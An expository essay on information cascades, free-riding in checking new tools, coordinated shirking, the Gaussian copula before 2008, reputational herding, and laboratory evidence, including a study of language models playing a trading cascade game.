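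In an office of a hundred, each worker with a favourable signal goes first with probability 0.034. If the tool is good, an average of 2.4 workers go first, and the chance that nobody does is still 9%. This gives the group almost no more information than an office of ten would get. Similarly, in the general model, which first circulated as Gale and Chamley (1992), adding people to a large enough group only adds to the number who delay. In the limit, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse.

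Groups can be less likely to stop trying a tool too soon when workers lose more by waiting. Gale and Chamley found that the risk of a collapse disappears when people have to wait long enough between chances to invest. In the ten-worker office, if workers lost half the gain by waiting a month instead of a tenth, everyone with a favourable signal would adopt today. If the tool is good, about seven would do so on average, and the other three could learn from them.

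Whether people wait also depends on the kind of news they expect. Frick and Ishii, in *Innovation Adoption by Forward-Looking Social Learners* (2015), modelled a large population that learns from the experience of earlier adopters. When people are watching for a failure, the number of adopters can follow an S-shaped curve. As the tool keeps working, people become more confident and lose more by waiting, so they will keep waiting only if information arrives faster. This requires adoption to speed up, which it does until few people are left. When people are watching for a breakthrough, they adopt as soon as they get the chance and stop adopting if none comes, so the curve is steepest at the start. An S-shaped curve is weak evidence of this kind of waiting, because adoption also follows one when people hear about a tool from its users.

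## Why can a firm fail to make its workers check a widely used tool?

A manager could require the ten workers to check the tool and dismiss anyone who doesn't. Tenev explains why this threat can fail when a tool suits many workers at once. A firm can easily replace one careless worker, but replacing half its staff might ruin it. The workers know this, so they can skip the check together, which Tenev calls coordinated shirking.

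People have long protected themselves by acting together. Tenev mentions eighteenth-century sailors who signed petitions in a circle, so that no name came first and the captain couldn't identify a ringleader. He also cites economists who argue that banks make similar bets because a government might let one bank fail but would have to rescue them if they all failed together.

### The manager's only weapon

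In the model, a share h of a firm's workers gets a new tool, which is good with probability π. As before, a worker produces 1 without the tool, 1 + g with a good one and 0 with a bad one. Before deciding whether to use the tool, she can check it, which takes effort c and gives the wrong result with probability ε.

The manager can't see whether a worker checked the tool or what she found. He sees only whether she uses it, and he pays each user a premium w immediately, before anyone knows the results. Later he sees whose work failed, but by then he can only dismiss people, each of whom loses the future value of the job, V.

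He must then replace them. He hires the nearest and best-qualified candidates first, and after that he has to pay for relocation or retraining. The cost of replacing a share x of the workforce, r(x), therefore rises faster than x.

In Tenev's model, the manager commits in advance to a dismissal rate γ, the probability that a worker whose work fails will lose her job. The rate can depend on how many workers have the tool. Without this commitment, the manager would never dismiss anyone, because the model has only one period and the damage would already be done. Tenev reports that an earlier version with repeated periods gave similar results.

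Suppose the tool is good with probability 0.9 and a good one adds 20% to output. A check is wrong one time in ten and takes 0.02 of effort. The premium is 0.1 and the job is worth 1. Replacing a fraction x of the staff costs the firm a share r(x) = 100x² of its ordinary output, so replacing 1% of the staff costs 1% of that output and replacing 10% costs all of it.

### The lowest dismissal rate that works

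A worker who uses the tool without checking it gets the premium for certain, and her work fails 10% of the time. A worker who checks gets an unfavourable result 18% of the time and then doesn't use the tool, so she loses 0.018 in expected premiums. Checking also takes 0.02 in effort. But it lowers her chance of failing from 10% to 1%, because she fails only if the tool is bad and her check misses it.

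Checking therefore costs her 0.038 and makes failure less likely by 0.09. With a job worth 1, it pays her if 0.09γ is at least 0.038. In general, the lowest dismissal rate that makes checking pay is

γ* = [c + (1 − π(1 − ε) − (1 − π)ε)w] / [(1 − π)(1 − ε)V]

which is 0.42 here. A lower rate would cost the manager money without persuading anyone to check, and a higher one would cost more than it needs to. If the job were worth less than 0.42 to her, even certain dismissal would not make her check.

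The firm pays the worker a premium of 0.1 to use the tool, which she could lose by checking it, because she might find that she shouldn't use it. This premium makes up nearly half of what the firm's threat must overcome to make her check.

### The share at which the threat stops paying

The manager gains from checks when they catch a bad tool, which saves 0.09 per user on average. He loses 0.018 when they wrongly reject a good one, so the net gain is 0.072 per user. Against this he has to set the dismissals. Tenev assumes that if a bad tool passes one worker's check, it passes everyone's. This happens 1% of the time, and the manager must then dismiss 42% of all the users. The threat is worth making only if

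h[(1 − π)(1 − ε) − πεg] ≥ (1 − π)ε · r(γ*h)

In the example this becomes 0.072h ≥ 0.178h², so h can be at most about 0.40. At that value, the manager would have to replace 17% of the staff after a missed flaw, at a cost of almost three times the firm's ordinary output.

| Share of workers with the tool | Gain from checks | Expected cost of dismissals | Do workers check? | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
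| 20% | 0.014 | 0.007 | Yes | 1.030 |
| 40% | 0.0288 | 0.0285 | Yes | 1.061 |
| 41% | 0.0295 | 0.0300 | No | 1.033 |
| 60% | 0.043 | 0.064 | No | 1.048 |
| 100% | 0.072 | 0.178 | No | 1.080 |

Just past the threshold, expected output falls from about 1.061 to 1.032. It does not recover until 77% of workers have the tool, so a tool that suits half the staff is worth less to this firm than one that suits 40%. The risk of a disaster, in which all the users fail together, also rises from 1% below the threshold to 10% above it.

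The loss to everyone combined is smaller than the loss of output, because workers who skip the check save the effort of doing it. Tenev's proof adds that saving to the loss instead of subtracting it. In the example, the loss at the threshold is about 0.021, not 0.037.

The result depends on each replacement costing more as the firm replaces more workers. If every replacement cost the same, the share h would cancel out of the condition, and whether the threat was worth making would not depend on how many workers used the tool. Here it would be worth making if each replacement cost less than about 17 times what a worker ordinarily produces.

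### Using a tool you know is bad

Suppose the tool has spread past the threshold, and one worker learns that it is bad. She will still use it, since using it earns her 0.1 now and she runs no risk of dismissal because the manager has given up that threat. Even if she is certain that her work will fail, she will stop only if the chance of losing her job is more than 10%.

This goes further than the free-riding in the volunteer's dilemma, where a worker who heard that the tool was bad would have dropped it. Tenev says that the problem would go away if one worker could check the tool and tell the others before they chose, but his model doesn't support this. Like her, the others would earn 0.1 by using the tool and would be safe, so news that the tool was bad would change nothing unless it reached the manager and he stopped paying the premium.

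Tenev adds that firms may not foresee the problem. Their pay and dismissal rules can work for years only because no tool has appeared that is both flawed and useful to most of the staff.

### Does the argument survive its slips?

Tenev's proofs contain several mistakes. Some of them hardly matter, but one assumption decides whether the threshold exists at all.

His first lemma gives the condition under which a worker should follow the result of her check. It assumes that after a favourable result the probability that the tool is good equals the accuracy of the check, which by the odds rule is true only when the prior is 0.5. In the example, a favourable result raises the belief that the tool is good from 0.9 to 0.988, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.5, but the lemma uses 0.9 and 0.1. It therefore implies that a worker should trust a favourable check only if a good tool adds at least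 11% to output, when 1.2% would be enough. If the prior were 0.3, the lemma's 11% would be too low, because the tool would have to add 26%.

The second lemma gives the condition for a check to be worth the effort, but it compares checking only with using the tool unchecked, and a worker could also keep to the old way. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and everything else stays the same. Unchecked use then yields 0.6 on average, checking yields 1.04 before effort, and the old way yields 1. By Tenev's condition, a check that takes 0.4 of effort is worthwhile, but the worker would do better with the old way if the check took more than 0.04.

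The same gap appears in the worker's own choice. In the main example, she does better by checking the tool than by ignoring it. If the premium were only 0.02, she would ignore the tool, and no dismissal rate would make her check it.

When Tenev calculates the threat's value to the manager, he counts the premium as a cost for every worker who has the tool, including those whose checks indicate that they shouldn't use it. Correcting this makes checks more attractive to the manager and raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50.

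The assumption that all the checks miss the same flaw matters far more. It is reasonable if everybody runs the same standard test or relies on the same vendor's figures. If workers check in different ways and their errors are independent, only a tenth of users fail to detect a bad tool, and the manager has to dismiss 42% of that tenth. Because replacement costs rise so steeply, the expected cost falls to a tenth of what it was. The threshold rises from 0.40 to about 4, so the manager can afford to threaten the whole workforce. It would return to 0.40 only if replacements were ten times as expensive.

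Tenev also ties the dismissal rate to the number of people who have the tool, but the manager could instead tie it to the number who fail. Suppose he dismisses workers who fail more or less alone and spares everybody when a large group fails. A worker who skips the check when her colleagues all check will usually fail alone if the tool is bad, so she has good reason to check. Everyone checking is then a stable outcome however widely the tool has spread, and if their checks err together, the manager never has to dismiss anyone. But nobody checking is also stable, because the workers then fail together and he spares them. This fits Tenev's remark that workers who expect their colleagues to be diligent will be diligent too. On this reading, the spread of a tool leaves the manager unable to rule out an outcome where nobody checks, but it doesn't make workers stop checking.

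### Pay, clawbacks and a known order

Tenev's preferred remedy is to pay workers for what they produce instead of what they are expected to produce. In the example, checking the tool takes 0.02 of effort and raises a worker's output by 0.072, so a worker paid a share of her output checks if that share is at least 28%. Paying the premium only to users whose work succeeds is not enough to make her check, because she would earn 0.09 on average by using the tool unchecked and 0.061, after effort, by checking it.

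Results may also take years to appear, long after the firm has paid for them. Tenev suggests clawbacks, which let a firm reclaim a bonus if the work later turns out badly. Reclaiming the premium of 0.1 for using the tool has the same weakness as paying it only for success. Without the threat of dismissal, a failure would have to cost the worker about 0.42, more than four times the premium, to make checking worthwhile. Paying her in shares would help even less if the firm is large, because one person's check has almost no effect on the share price.

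In 2013 the European Union capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. Tenev argues that such caps could make shirking worse because they loosen the link between pay and results. That is right for bonuses that depend on results, but a bonus paid before the results are in works like the premium w in his model, and a smaller w makes checking easier to enforce. If the premium in the example were 0.03 instead of 0.1, the dismissal rate that makes workers check would fall to 0.28, and the threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.90.

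His other remedy still relies on dismissal but removes the protection workers get from failing together. The manager announces that whenever a group of workers fails, he will dismiss the most senior of them. Tenev compares this to a police officer who can stop only one speeding car and always stops the one in front. Nobody wants to be in front, so the group slows down. Similarly, the most senior worker checks the tool, which puts the next most senior in line for dismissal, so he checks too, and so on down the list.

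How many workers on the list have reason to check depends again on whether the checks err together. If they do, everybody in the example has reason to check. If the errors are independent, each extra colleague ahead of a worker makes it a little more likely that one of them will fail and take the blame. A check is still just worthwhile for the ninth worker in line, but not for the tenth. Since the tenth will certainly fail if the tool is bad, everybody behind him is safe and skips the check as well. One threatened dismissal can therefore make about nine people check, whether the firm has ten workers or a thousand. A larger firm could draw up a separate order for each team of nine.

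Tenev also lists practical limits. Workers may know that many others use the tool without knowing which ones, and people who joined on the same day have no order of seniority. Long-serving staff may also be the ones the firm most needs to keep, which would make the threat harder to believe.

### The formula that nobody trusted

Tenev's main case is the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis to price pools of loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of claims on such a pool, sold to investors in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranches lose money only if many borrowers default at once, so their price depends on how much defaults tend to happen together.

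The formula estimates how likely losses of different sizes are on a pool of loans, using each borrower's chance of default and a figure for the correlation between them. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, illustrate it with a large pool of loans that each have a 2% chance of default. If the correlation is 0.01, the loss is almost always close to 2%. If it is 0.99, the pool behaves almost like a single loan, with a real chance of losing nearly everything, though the expected loss is still 2%.

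Their companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014), reports that in eight interviews with the banks' own modellers before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the formula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, the most junior, came closest to defending it but said it underestimated extreme events. All five pointed out that the formula could match market prices only if the user put in a different correlation for each tranche, although the tranches were claims on the same pool. One called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

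Nearly all of them kept using it, and MacKenzie and Spears trace this to how banks worked. Most deals ran for five to ten years, and traders wanted the bank to record the whole expected profit on the first day so that it counted toward that year's bonus. Accountants and auditors accepted a first-day profit if the valuation rested on the standard formula. Risk controllers used the same formula to judge whether a trader had protected the bank against losses.

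If a modeller had used a better formula than the standard one, risk controllers would have thought the trades badly protected, and the modeller could have lost money for years while everyone else went on pricing with the standard formula. Each month a data company compared each bank's prices for a set of imaginary deals with the average of other banks' prices, and a bank's accountants were happy when the two were close. J.P. Morgan, whose staff had developed the standard version, did not use it internally until a year later, and then only because everyone else did. In January 2007 one modeller said a model's most important role in investment banking was as "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss.

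This supports two parts of Tenev's account. Banks paid people before anyone knew how their work had turned out. Many traders would leave within five years, and almost all would leave before a ten-year deal ended. People also kept using tools they knew were flawed, as his model predicts.

The banking case supports the rest of Tenev's argument much less well. The modellers had examined the formula and found its faults, so this wasn't a failure to check. MacKenzie and Spears attribute its survival to accounting rules, risk control and the need for traders at different banks to communicate in shared terms, not to the cost of replacing staff. Tenev's model lets a worker return to the old method and lose only the premium, but the banks' own controls penalised anyone who tried, as Tenev acknowledges in a note. The pressure to use the formula was more like the pressure to use a common file format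 than like coordinated shirking.

The derivatives departments that used the formula in this way lost up to about a billion dollars each, which a global bank can survive. The ruinous losses, such as $34 billion at Citigroup and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch, came from CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities. These CDOs depended on credit-rating agencies, which used simpler versions of the formula. For securities backed by subprime mortgages, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. Some firms ran computer programs to find the riskiest pool that would still get a top rating. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that people who understood the ratings very well exploited them, and they warn against explaining the crisis by selfish incentives alone.

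Firms in that part of the market did neglect checking, leaving it to the rating agencies. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had no model of its own. This is ordinary free-riding, which can happen even when managers are not afraid to dismiss people.

The interviews are limited evidence of what people believed at the time. MacKenzie, Spears and a colleague carried out 114 interviews, but only 29 before the summer of 2007. Anyone who spoke later had a reason to say they had doubted the formula all along. The five early opinions are the most valuable, but even they came after a smaller market upset in May 2005 had shaken confidence in the formula.

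Many people in finance lost their jobs after 2008, which seems to contradict a model in which a large enough group is safe. Tenev replies that his imaginary firm never shrinks, and that a single worker could not have affected whether the crash happened. She could therefore expect that using the industry's standard formula would not count against her. His second case is generative AI, for which in 2025 he could point to rapid spread and the difficulty of judging its output, but not to a large-scale failure like the crash.

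### Being wrong in company

Tenev's workers are safe in a crowd because the firm can't afford to replace them. A crowd can also protect people who are easy to replace, if failing together makes each of them look less incompetent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. This can be rational for the managers even when it is wasteful for everyone else.

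*Herd Behavior and Investment* models managers who are either good or bad judges and don't know which, according to a comment on the paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000). Good judges get useful evidence and bad judges get noise. Employers later see what each manager chose and how it turned out, and revise their opinion of her.

Suppose Ann and Bob are managers who decide in turn whether to buy a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a 50% chance of being a good judge. In the extreme case, all good judges see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while a bad judge's evidence is right 50% of the time. Ann buys the tool because her evidence favours it, but Bob's evidence is unfavourable. If employers assume that he acts on his evidence, they will estimate the probability that he is a good judge as follows.

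| Bob's choice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same as Ann's | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| The opposite of Ann's | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Two good judges would always agree, so if Bob and Ann disagree, at least one of them is a bad judge. Being wrong alone is therefore far worse for Bob's reputation than being wrong with Ann. Their evidence conflicts, which leaves the tool as likely to be good as bad. Bob's expected reputation is 0.56 if he copies Ann and 0.33 if he doesn't, so he copies her. Employers who understand this learn nothing from his choice and keep their opinion of him at 0.50, which is still better than the 0.33 he would expect if he disagreed with her.

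Bob has evidence against the tool but doesn't share it. Workers in a cascade also fail to share their evidence, whereas Tenev's workers never gather any. In the simple cascade model, a worker copies because earlier choices are good evidence for her own decision, but Bob would copy Ann even if he knew that the firm would do better to reject the tool.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required good judges to make the same mistakes. If good judges' evidence were independent, employers would judge Bob only by whether he was right, and in the example he would have no reason to prefer either choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this holds only if the prior has one exact value, which is 0.5 in the example.

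Suppose the prior is 0.6 instead, and the good judges' evidence is independent. After Ann buys the tool, Bob's unfavourable evidence cancels hers and brings his belief back to 0.6. Buying is then more likely to prove right than rejecting, so his expected reputation is higher if he buys (0.48) than if he rejects (0.42). He therefore buys, which is against the firm's interest if the tool is so expensive that the firm should buy it only when the belief is above 0.7. Ottaviani and Sørensen also proved that this kind of herding is certain to start once enough managers have chosen in turn, whatever the prior.

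When colleagues all rely on the same sources, they tend to make the same mistakes. This gives a worker who only wants to be right less reason to follow them, but it gives a worker who wants to avoid looking incompetent more reason, because dissent stands out more. That difference offers a way to tell the two kinds of herding apart. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models experts such as stock analysts and predicts more copying when their information is highly correlated. It also predicts that experts with a high reputation copy less, because they trust their own evidence more and a mistake would harm them less.

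The wish to fail alongside others also affects when people admit failure. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers keep unsuccessful projects going until a shock hits the whole industry, because their own failure attracts less notice when some good projects have to close too. By this argument, a manager who privately learned that a tool was bad would keep using it until many others were dropping theirs. Until then, outsiders would see its continued use as evidence in its favour.

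## Do people herd and free-ride in the laboratory?

Laboratory subjects copy each other and leave testing to each other, but not quite as the simple models predict. Their cascades of copying keep breaking, and they buy more evidence than self-interest would justify. They hold back from testing most clearly when they can see the results of someone else's trial.

### Six guesses about an urn

Most of these experiments adapt a design that the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997. Six people play for money in the urn game described earlier. Each in turn privately draws a ball, then announces a guess that everyone hears. The ball indicates the correct urn two times in three. It stands for a private signal, and the guess stands for the decision to adopt or reject the tool.

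Cascades formed in most rounds. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, tabulates 45 rounds from this experiment and counts a cascade whenever one urn led by two guesses. In 64% of the rounds a cascade formed and lasted to the sixth person, and in another 27% one formed and then broke. Goeree and colleagues found that their own subjects went by their own ball 85% of the time when their evidence was evenly balanced. If people in this experiment did the same, 23% of cascades should start on the wrong urn, because the signals are so weak.

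People who broke a cascade had usually drawn a ball that pointed away from the urn everybody else was choosing. People who drew such a ball followed it more than 25% of the time, although in theory they never should. People whose ball agreed with the others' choices went against them only about 5% of the time.

### Longer lines

A line of six people is too short to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with lines of 20 and 40. The players were mostly students at Caltech and UCLA, who earned $1 for a right guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. In some sessions a ball indicated the right answer five times in nine, and in others six times in nine. The simple model predicts one cascade per round, lasting until the end, but this happened in 25 of 322 rounds.

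| Accuracy of a ball | People in line | Rounds | Rounds with one unbroken cascade | Cascades per round | People who followed before a cascade ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

A break gave the rest of the line useful information, because 84% of the people who broke a cascade had a ball that pointed to the other urn. The next person followed her own ball about three times in four. After a wrong cascade broke, the group's next cascade was on the right urn more than 21% of the time, whereas after a correct one broke, the next was wrong less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were therefore right more often than early ones, but the correction was slow. In lines of 40 with the weaker signal, 89% of the wrong cascades that broke and re-formed did so on the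 same wrong urn.

The same behaviour would change the ten-worker office considerably. Suppose Ann and Bob have both adopted the tool, so that the public belief is 0.753, and later workers reject it at roughly the rates in Anderson and Holt's game, which are 25% if their signal is unfavourable and 5% if it is favourable. Each further adoption then has probability 0.89 if the tool is good and 0.81 if it is bad, so it multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 1.10 instead of leaving them unchanged. Ten more adoptions raise the public belief to 0.89. A single rejection lowers it from 0.753 to 0.64, cancelling nearly six adoptions, and the next worker will then follow her own signal.

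Goeree and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake loses them more money, and everybody allows for this. They prove that in such a group the public belief eventually reaches the truth, because every choice reveals some information. The data fit the idea that the size of the loss matters. By the odds rule, the first person in a cascade whose ball disagrees with it loses about 7 cents on average by following the ball when balls are right five times in nine, 22 cents when they are right six times in nine, and 33 cents when they are right three times in four. In lines of 20, the share of rounds with a single unbroken cascade was 4%, 13% and 93% respectively. The 93% figure is less secure than the others because it comes from one extra session of 30 rounds.

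The simple cascade looks most realistic where people's signals about a tool are fairly good. Where signals are poor, people lose so little by going against the majority that many do, and the group keeps learning.

### How much evidence it takes to overrule your own

Cascades break partly because people trust their own evidence too much. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and calculated how often a person's own signal was wrong in each situation that subjects had faced. On average, people went against their signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although odds just above 1 to 1 should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, people did so less than half the time. An earlier draft put their earnings in those situations at 53% of what was possible, hardly more than they would have earned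 by choosing at random.

By that standard Carol would not join the cascade, because after two adoptions and an unfavourable signal of her own, she puts the probability that the tool is good at 0.57, or odds of only 1.3 to 1.

*Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a later comment by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), argues that Weizsäcker's method made subjects look worse than they were. Weizsäcker estimated everything from the records, including the accuracy of the signals, which the experimenters had told the subjects. In a small sample, signals can mislead people unusually often by chance. In four of the set-ups, the records even imply that the first person in line, who has nobody to follow, would have done better to go against her own signal.

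To see how much this mattered, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to imaginary players who weigh the evidence correctly and make few mistakes. These players followed others 88% of the time when doing so was right, but the method estimated the rate at 61%. The researchers then reanalysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, using the true signal accuracies. About 95% of the data were the same as Weizsäcker's.

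| When following others is the better choice | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Belief against her own signal at which a person follows others half the time | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| How often people make the better choice | 44% | 60% |

People earned 87% of what the better choice would have brought them when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. So people are reluctant to follow, but this costs them much less than Weizsäcker thought. Carol, at 0.57, would still more often go by her own signal.

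A worker's reluctance to go against her own signal might help her colleagues. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time, and each worker follows her own unless the probability that it is wrong is above 0.61. If everyone knows this, every choice reveals a signal until one side leads by three, and then everyone follows that side. The side they follow is right 77% of the time, compared with 63% when workers abandon their signals as soon as they are more likely wrong than right, and toss a coin when the odds are even.

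### When nobody can see who declined

In the urn game, everyone hears each guess in order. Workers more often know roughly how many colleagues use a tool, but not how many considered it and decided against it. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, tested this situation with groups of 3, 10 and 19. Subjects chose whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, as in the ten-worker office, and saw how many earlier members of the group had invested. They did not know their own place in line. They stated in advance what they would do for every possible number of earlier investments, so that they could not infer their place from how much time had passed.

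In theory, only cascades of investing can form. A person with an unfavourable signal should invest once she sees 2 earlier investments in a group of 3, 4 in a group of 10, or 7 in a group of 19. A person with a favourable signal should always invest, even if she sees no earlier investments, because she might be first rather than following several people who declined.

The second rule holds only by a narrow margin in large groups. If everyone else follows their own signal when they see no investments, the odds rule gives a person with a favourable signal a belief of 0.60 in a group of 3, but only 0.507 in a group of 10 and 0.5003 in a group of 19. An empty record is weaker evidence against investing if others are holding back. If half of those with favourable signals decline to go first, the belief in a group of 10 rises to 0.55.

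In the groups of 10 and 19, subjects who saw no earlier investments invested less than half the time. Cavatorta and colleagues conclude that these subjects gave their own signals too little weight, which is the opposite of what the pooled experiments found. They reached the same conclusion after allowing for how other subjects actually behaved. But subjects also needed to see more earlier investments than the theory predicts before they would invest despite an unfavourable signal, as in the pooled experiments. Both mistakes reduce investment. Subjects in the larger groups invested at most 40% of the time, whereas the theory predicts almost 60%.

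The standard urn game could not have revealed the first mistake. Once one urn leads by two, the theory tells everyone to follow, so the only possible error is to follow too little. The experiment therefore weakens any general claim that people are stubborn about their private evidence. They seem to resist following a crowd of adopters but to treat the absence of adopters as a bad sign. Both tendencies could work against a good tool that few colleagues have started using.

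### Language models in a trading game

AI may soon make some of the decisions that people now make by watching others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a preliminary draft, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a cascade experiment with language models in place of people. The original experiment, published in 2009 by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, had 32 financial professionals as subjects. Traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing, after seeing earlier trades and, in most cases, a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The price of the asset moved with the trades, unlike the cost of adopting the tool in the ten-worker office.

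Hansen and Lee used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. On average across the three, 56 to 92% of the models' decisions were what the researchers call rational, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46 to 51% of the professionals' decisions. Cascade trades, in which the trader does the same whatever the signal, made up 0 to 5% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their signals, they always traded against the majority. Telling a model that it was a human, a professional trader or a robo-adviser made no difference, nor did raising the stakes to millions of pounds.

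"Rational" here means buying on a good signal and selling on a bad one. That is the best policy in one version of the game, where the price reflects everything that earlier trades reveal. In another version, there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value. Traders with signals know when something has happened, but the dealer who sets the price does not, so the price adjusts too little. After two consecutive purchases it would be only about 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, while a trader with a bad signal should put the value at about 69, so she should ignore her signal and buy. A model that always followed its signal would score well on the researchers' measure but make the wrong trade. Hansen and Lee also found that the reasons the models gave for their trades did not fully account for how private information accumulates in the price.

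The researchers also changed the colours of the signals. The models did as well as before when green stood for good news and red for bad, but they made very few rational decisions when the colours were swapped. People might make mistakes with the swapped colours too, but they would not all make the same ones. If many traders relied on one model, a misreading like this would affect all of them together, and they would look to an outsider like a herd even though nobody had copied anybody.

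### Paying for a signal

Signals were free in the experiments described so far. In *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged a small price for each signal in the urn game. In theory, as with Ann and Bob, only the first person should buy a signal, and everyone else should copy her guess. Subjects bought too many signals, though fewer as a cascade went on, and the theory predicted their behaviour poorly.

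Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute this to limits on how far people can follow each other's reasoning. To copy Ann with confidence, Bob has to believe that she bought a signal and used it properly. Carol has to believe this too, and also that Bob understood it and so copied Ann without buying a signal. Each later person needs another step of reasoning. The researchers estimated a separate error rate for each step and found that inferences became much noisier with more steps, so subjects relied only on short chains of reasoning. Subjects also seemed to think that those before them made more mistakes than they really did.

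A little distrust is enough to make a check worth buying. In the ten-worker office, if Bob thinks there is a probability e that Ann chose at random, his belief in the tool after she adopts it is 0.7 − 0.2e. His own check would be right 70% of the time, so it is worth the difference, 0.2e, to him. At a price of 0.04, he should buy it if he thinks e is more than one in five. Since people in these games make mistakes, some of the extra buying is sensible.

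The extra signals can also help people who choose later. If Bob checks and follows the result, his choice gives them information that copying Ann would not have given. People in this game free-rode less than the theory predicts, even though the principle that a later person should stop paying for evidence is simple in the abstract.

### Trying a tool while others watch

If a worker buys a signal, her colleagues can only guess at it from her choice, but if she tries a tool in full view, they see the result itself. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) tested this in *Be My Guinea Pig* with a game for two players over two periods. In each period, both chose between a safe income and a gamble whose chance of success neither knew. Both saw the first period's results before the second began. The players had different safe incomes, and both knew this, so one usually had less to lose by going first.

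Suppose a gamble is a single draw that pays a prize R if it succeeds, and every chance of success is equally likely at the start. On average the gamble pays half of R. A player whose partner plays safe should gamble if her safe income is below 0.556R, because a win would show that it is worth gambling again. If her partner gambles, she can learn from his draw, so she should gamble only if her safe income is below 0.483R. A player whose safe income is between 0.483R and 0.556R should therefore free-ride if her partner gambles and gamble if he plays safe.

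Subjects free-rode less than the theory predicts when free-riding was the better choice, and more when gambling was better. They behaved as though they undervalued information. But they were good at working out who should go first. When only one player gambled in the first period, it was the player the theory predicted at least 96% of the time.

Hoelzemann and Klein gave subjects a harder problem, the sales-team game in which a single breakthrough proves that a tool is good. Their 100 subjects, at a university in Sydney, played six games each in groups of two or three. They could switch between the safe option and the risky one at any moment, and their screens showed what the others in their group chose and earned. In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everybody or bad for everybody, so subjects could learn from each other's trials. In the other half, the control, each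 person's risky option was good or bad independently, so nobody could learn from the others' results. Both halves faced the same random outcomes, drawn in advance. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average.

The table shows the share of their time that people spent on the risky option. It covers the time until anyone in the group had a breakthrough in the groups with a common option, and until the person had their own first breakthrough in the control groups.

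| | Pairs, common option | Pairs, control | Trios, common option | Trios, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole game | 0.594 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.839 |
| Whole game, as predicted if everyone tries until the single-person cut-off and then stops | 0.609 | 0.820 | 0.517 | 0.853 |
| Beliefs at which trying is best whatever others do | 0.675 | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.932 |
| Beliefs at which theory predicts free-riding | 0.505 | 0.776 | 0.510 | 0.779 |

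The gap over the whole game is large, but it would exist even if nobody slackened before the cut-off, because people who learn from each other become pessimistic sooner when no breakthrough comes. Without a breakthrough, one person trying alone takes 119 seconds to reach the cut-off belief of 0.2326, while a pair who both try take 60 seconds and a trio 40. Groups therefore stop with more of the game left. The second row of the table allows for this, and its figures are very close to what subjects did.

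To isolate free-riding, Hoelzemann and Klein compared people who held the same belief, so faster learning can't explain a difference between them. They looked at beliefs between 0.233 and about 0.34 for pairs, or 0.36 for trios, where it is worthwhile for one person to try the tool but tempting to let somebody else do it. In that range, subjects with a common option tried it about a third less than the control groups did.

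Even this comparison needs care, because subjects with a common option also held back at higher beliefs (third row), where a selfish person gains by trying the tool whatever her partners do. For pairs, use of the tool dropped significantly more steeply between the two ranges than in the control, which suggests that they were responding to the temptation to free-ride. For trios the drop was not significantly steeper, and their gap from the control was a little wider at the beliefs where free-riding doesn't pay. Some of the holding back may therefore be a cruder habit of easing off whenever others are working on the same problem. The researchers suggest that subjects may have meant to free-ride where it pays but got the range of beliefs wrong.

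The pattern of play looks more like free-riding than the averages do. Before the first breakthrough, exactly one member of a pair was trying the risky option 63% of the time, against 20% in the control. For trios the figures were 50% and 8%. Subjects also switched back and forth far more often than in the control, where about 80% tried the risky option for a while and then stopped for good. Fewer than a third did so when the option was common to the group. This resembles the turn-taking that the theory allows, in which each person does some of the testing and watches the rest.

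However, subjects persisted past the point where a selfish person should give up, which is a belief of 0.2326. The longest game lasted 230 seconds, enough for every kind of group to fall below that threshold. Pairs with a common option then still tried the option 51% of the time and trios 33%, when in theory selfish subjects should never have tried it. A pair acting as one should continue until its belief falls to 0.164, so some of this persistence was good for the group. But control subjects, who had no colleagues to benefit, persisted even more, at 66% and 76%, so generosity is an unlikely explanation.

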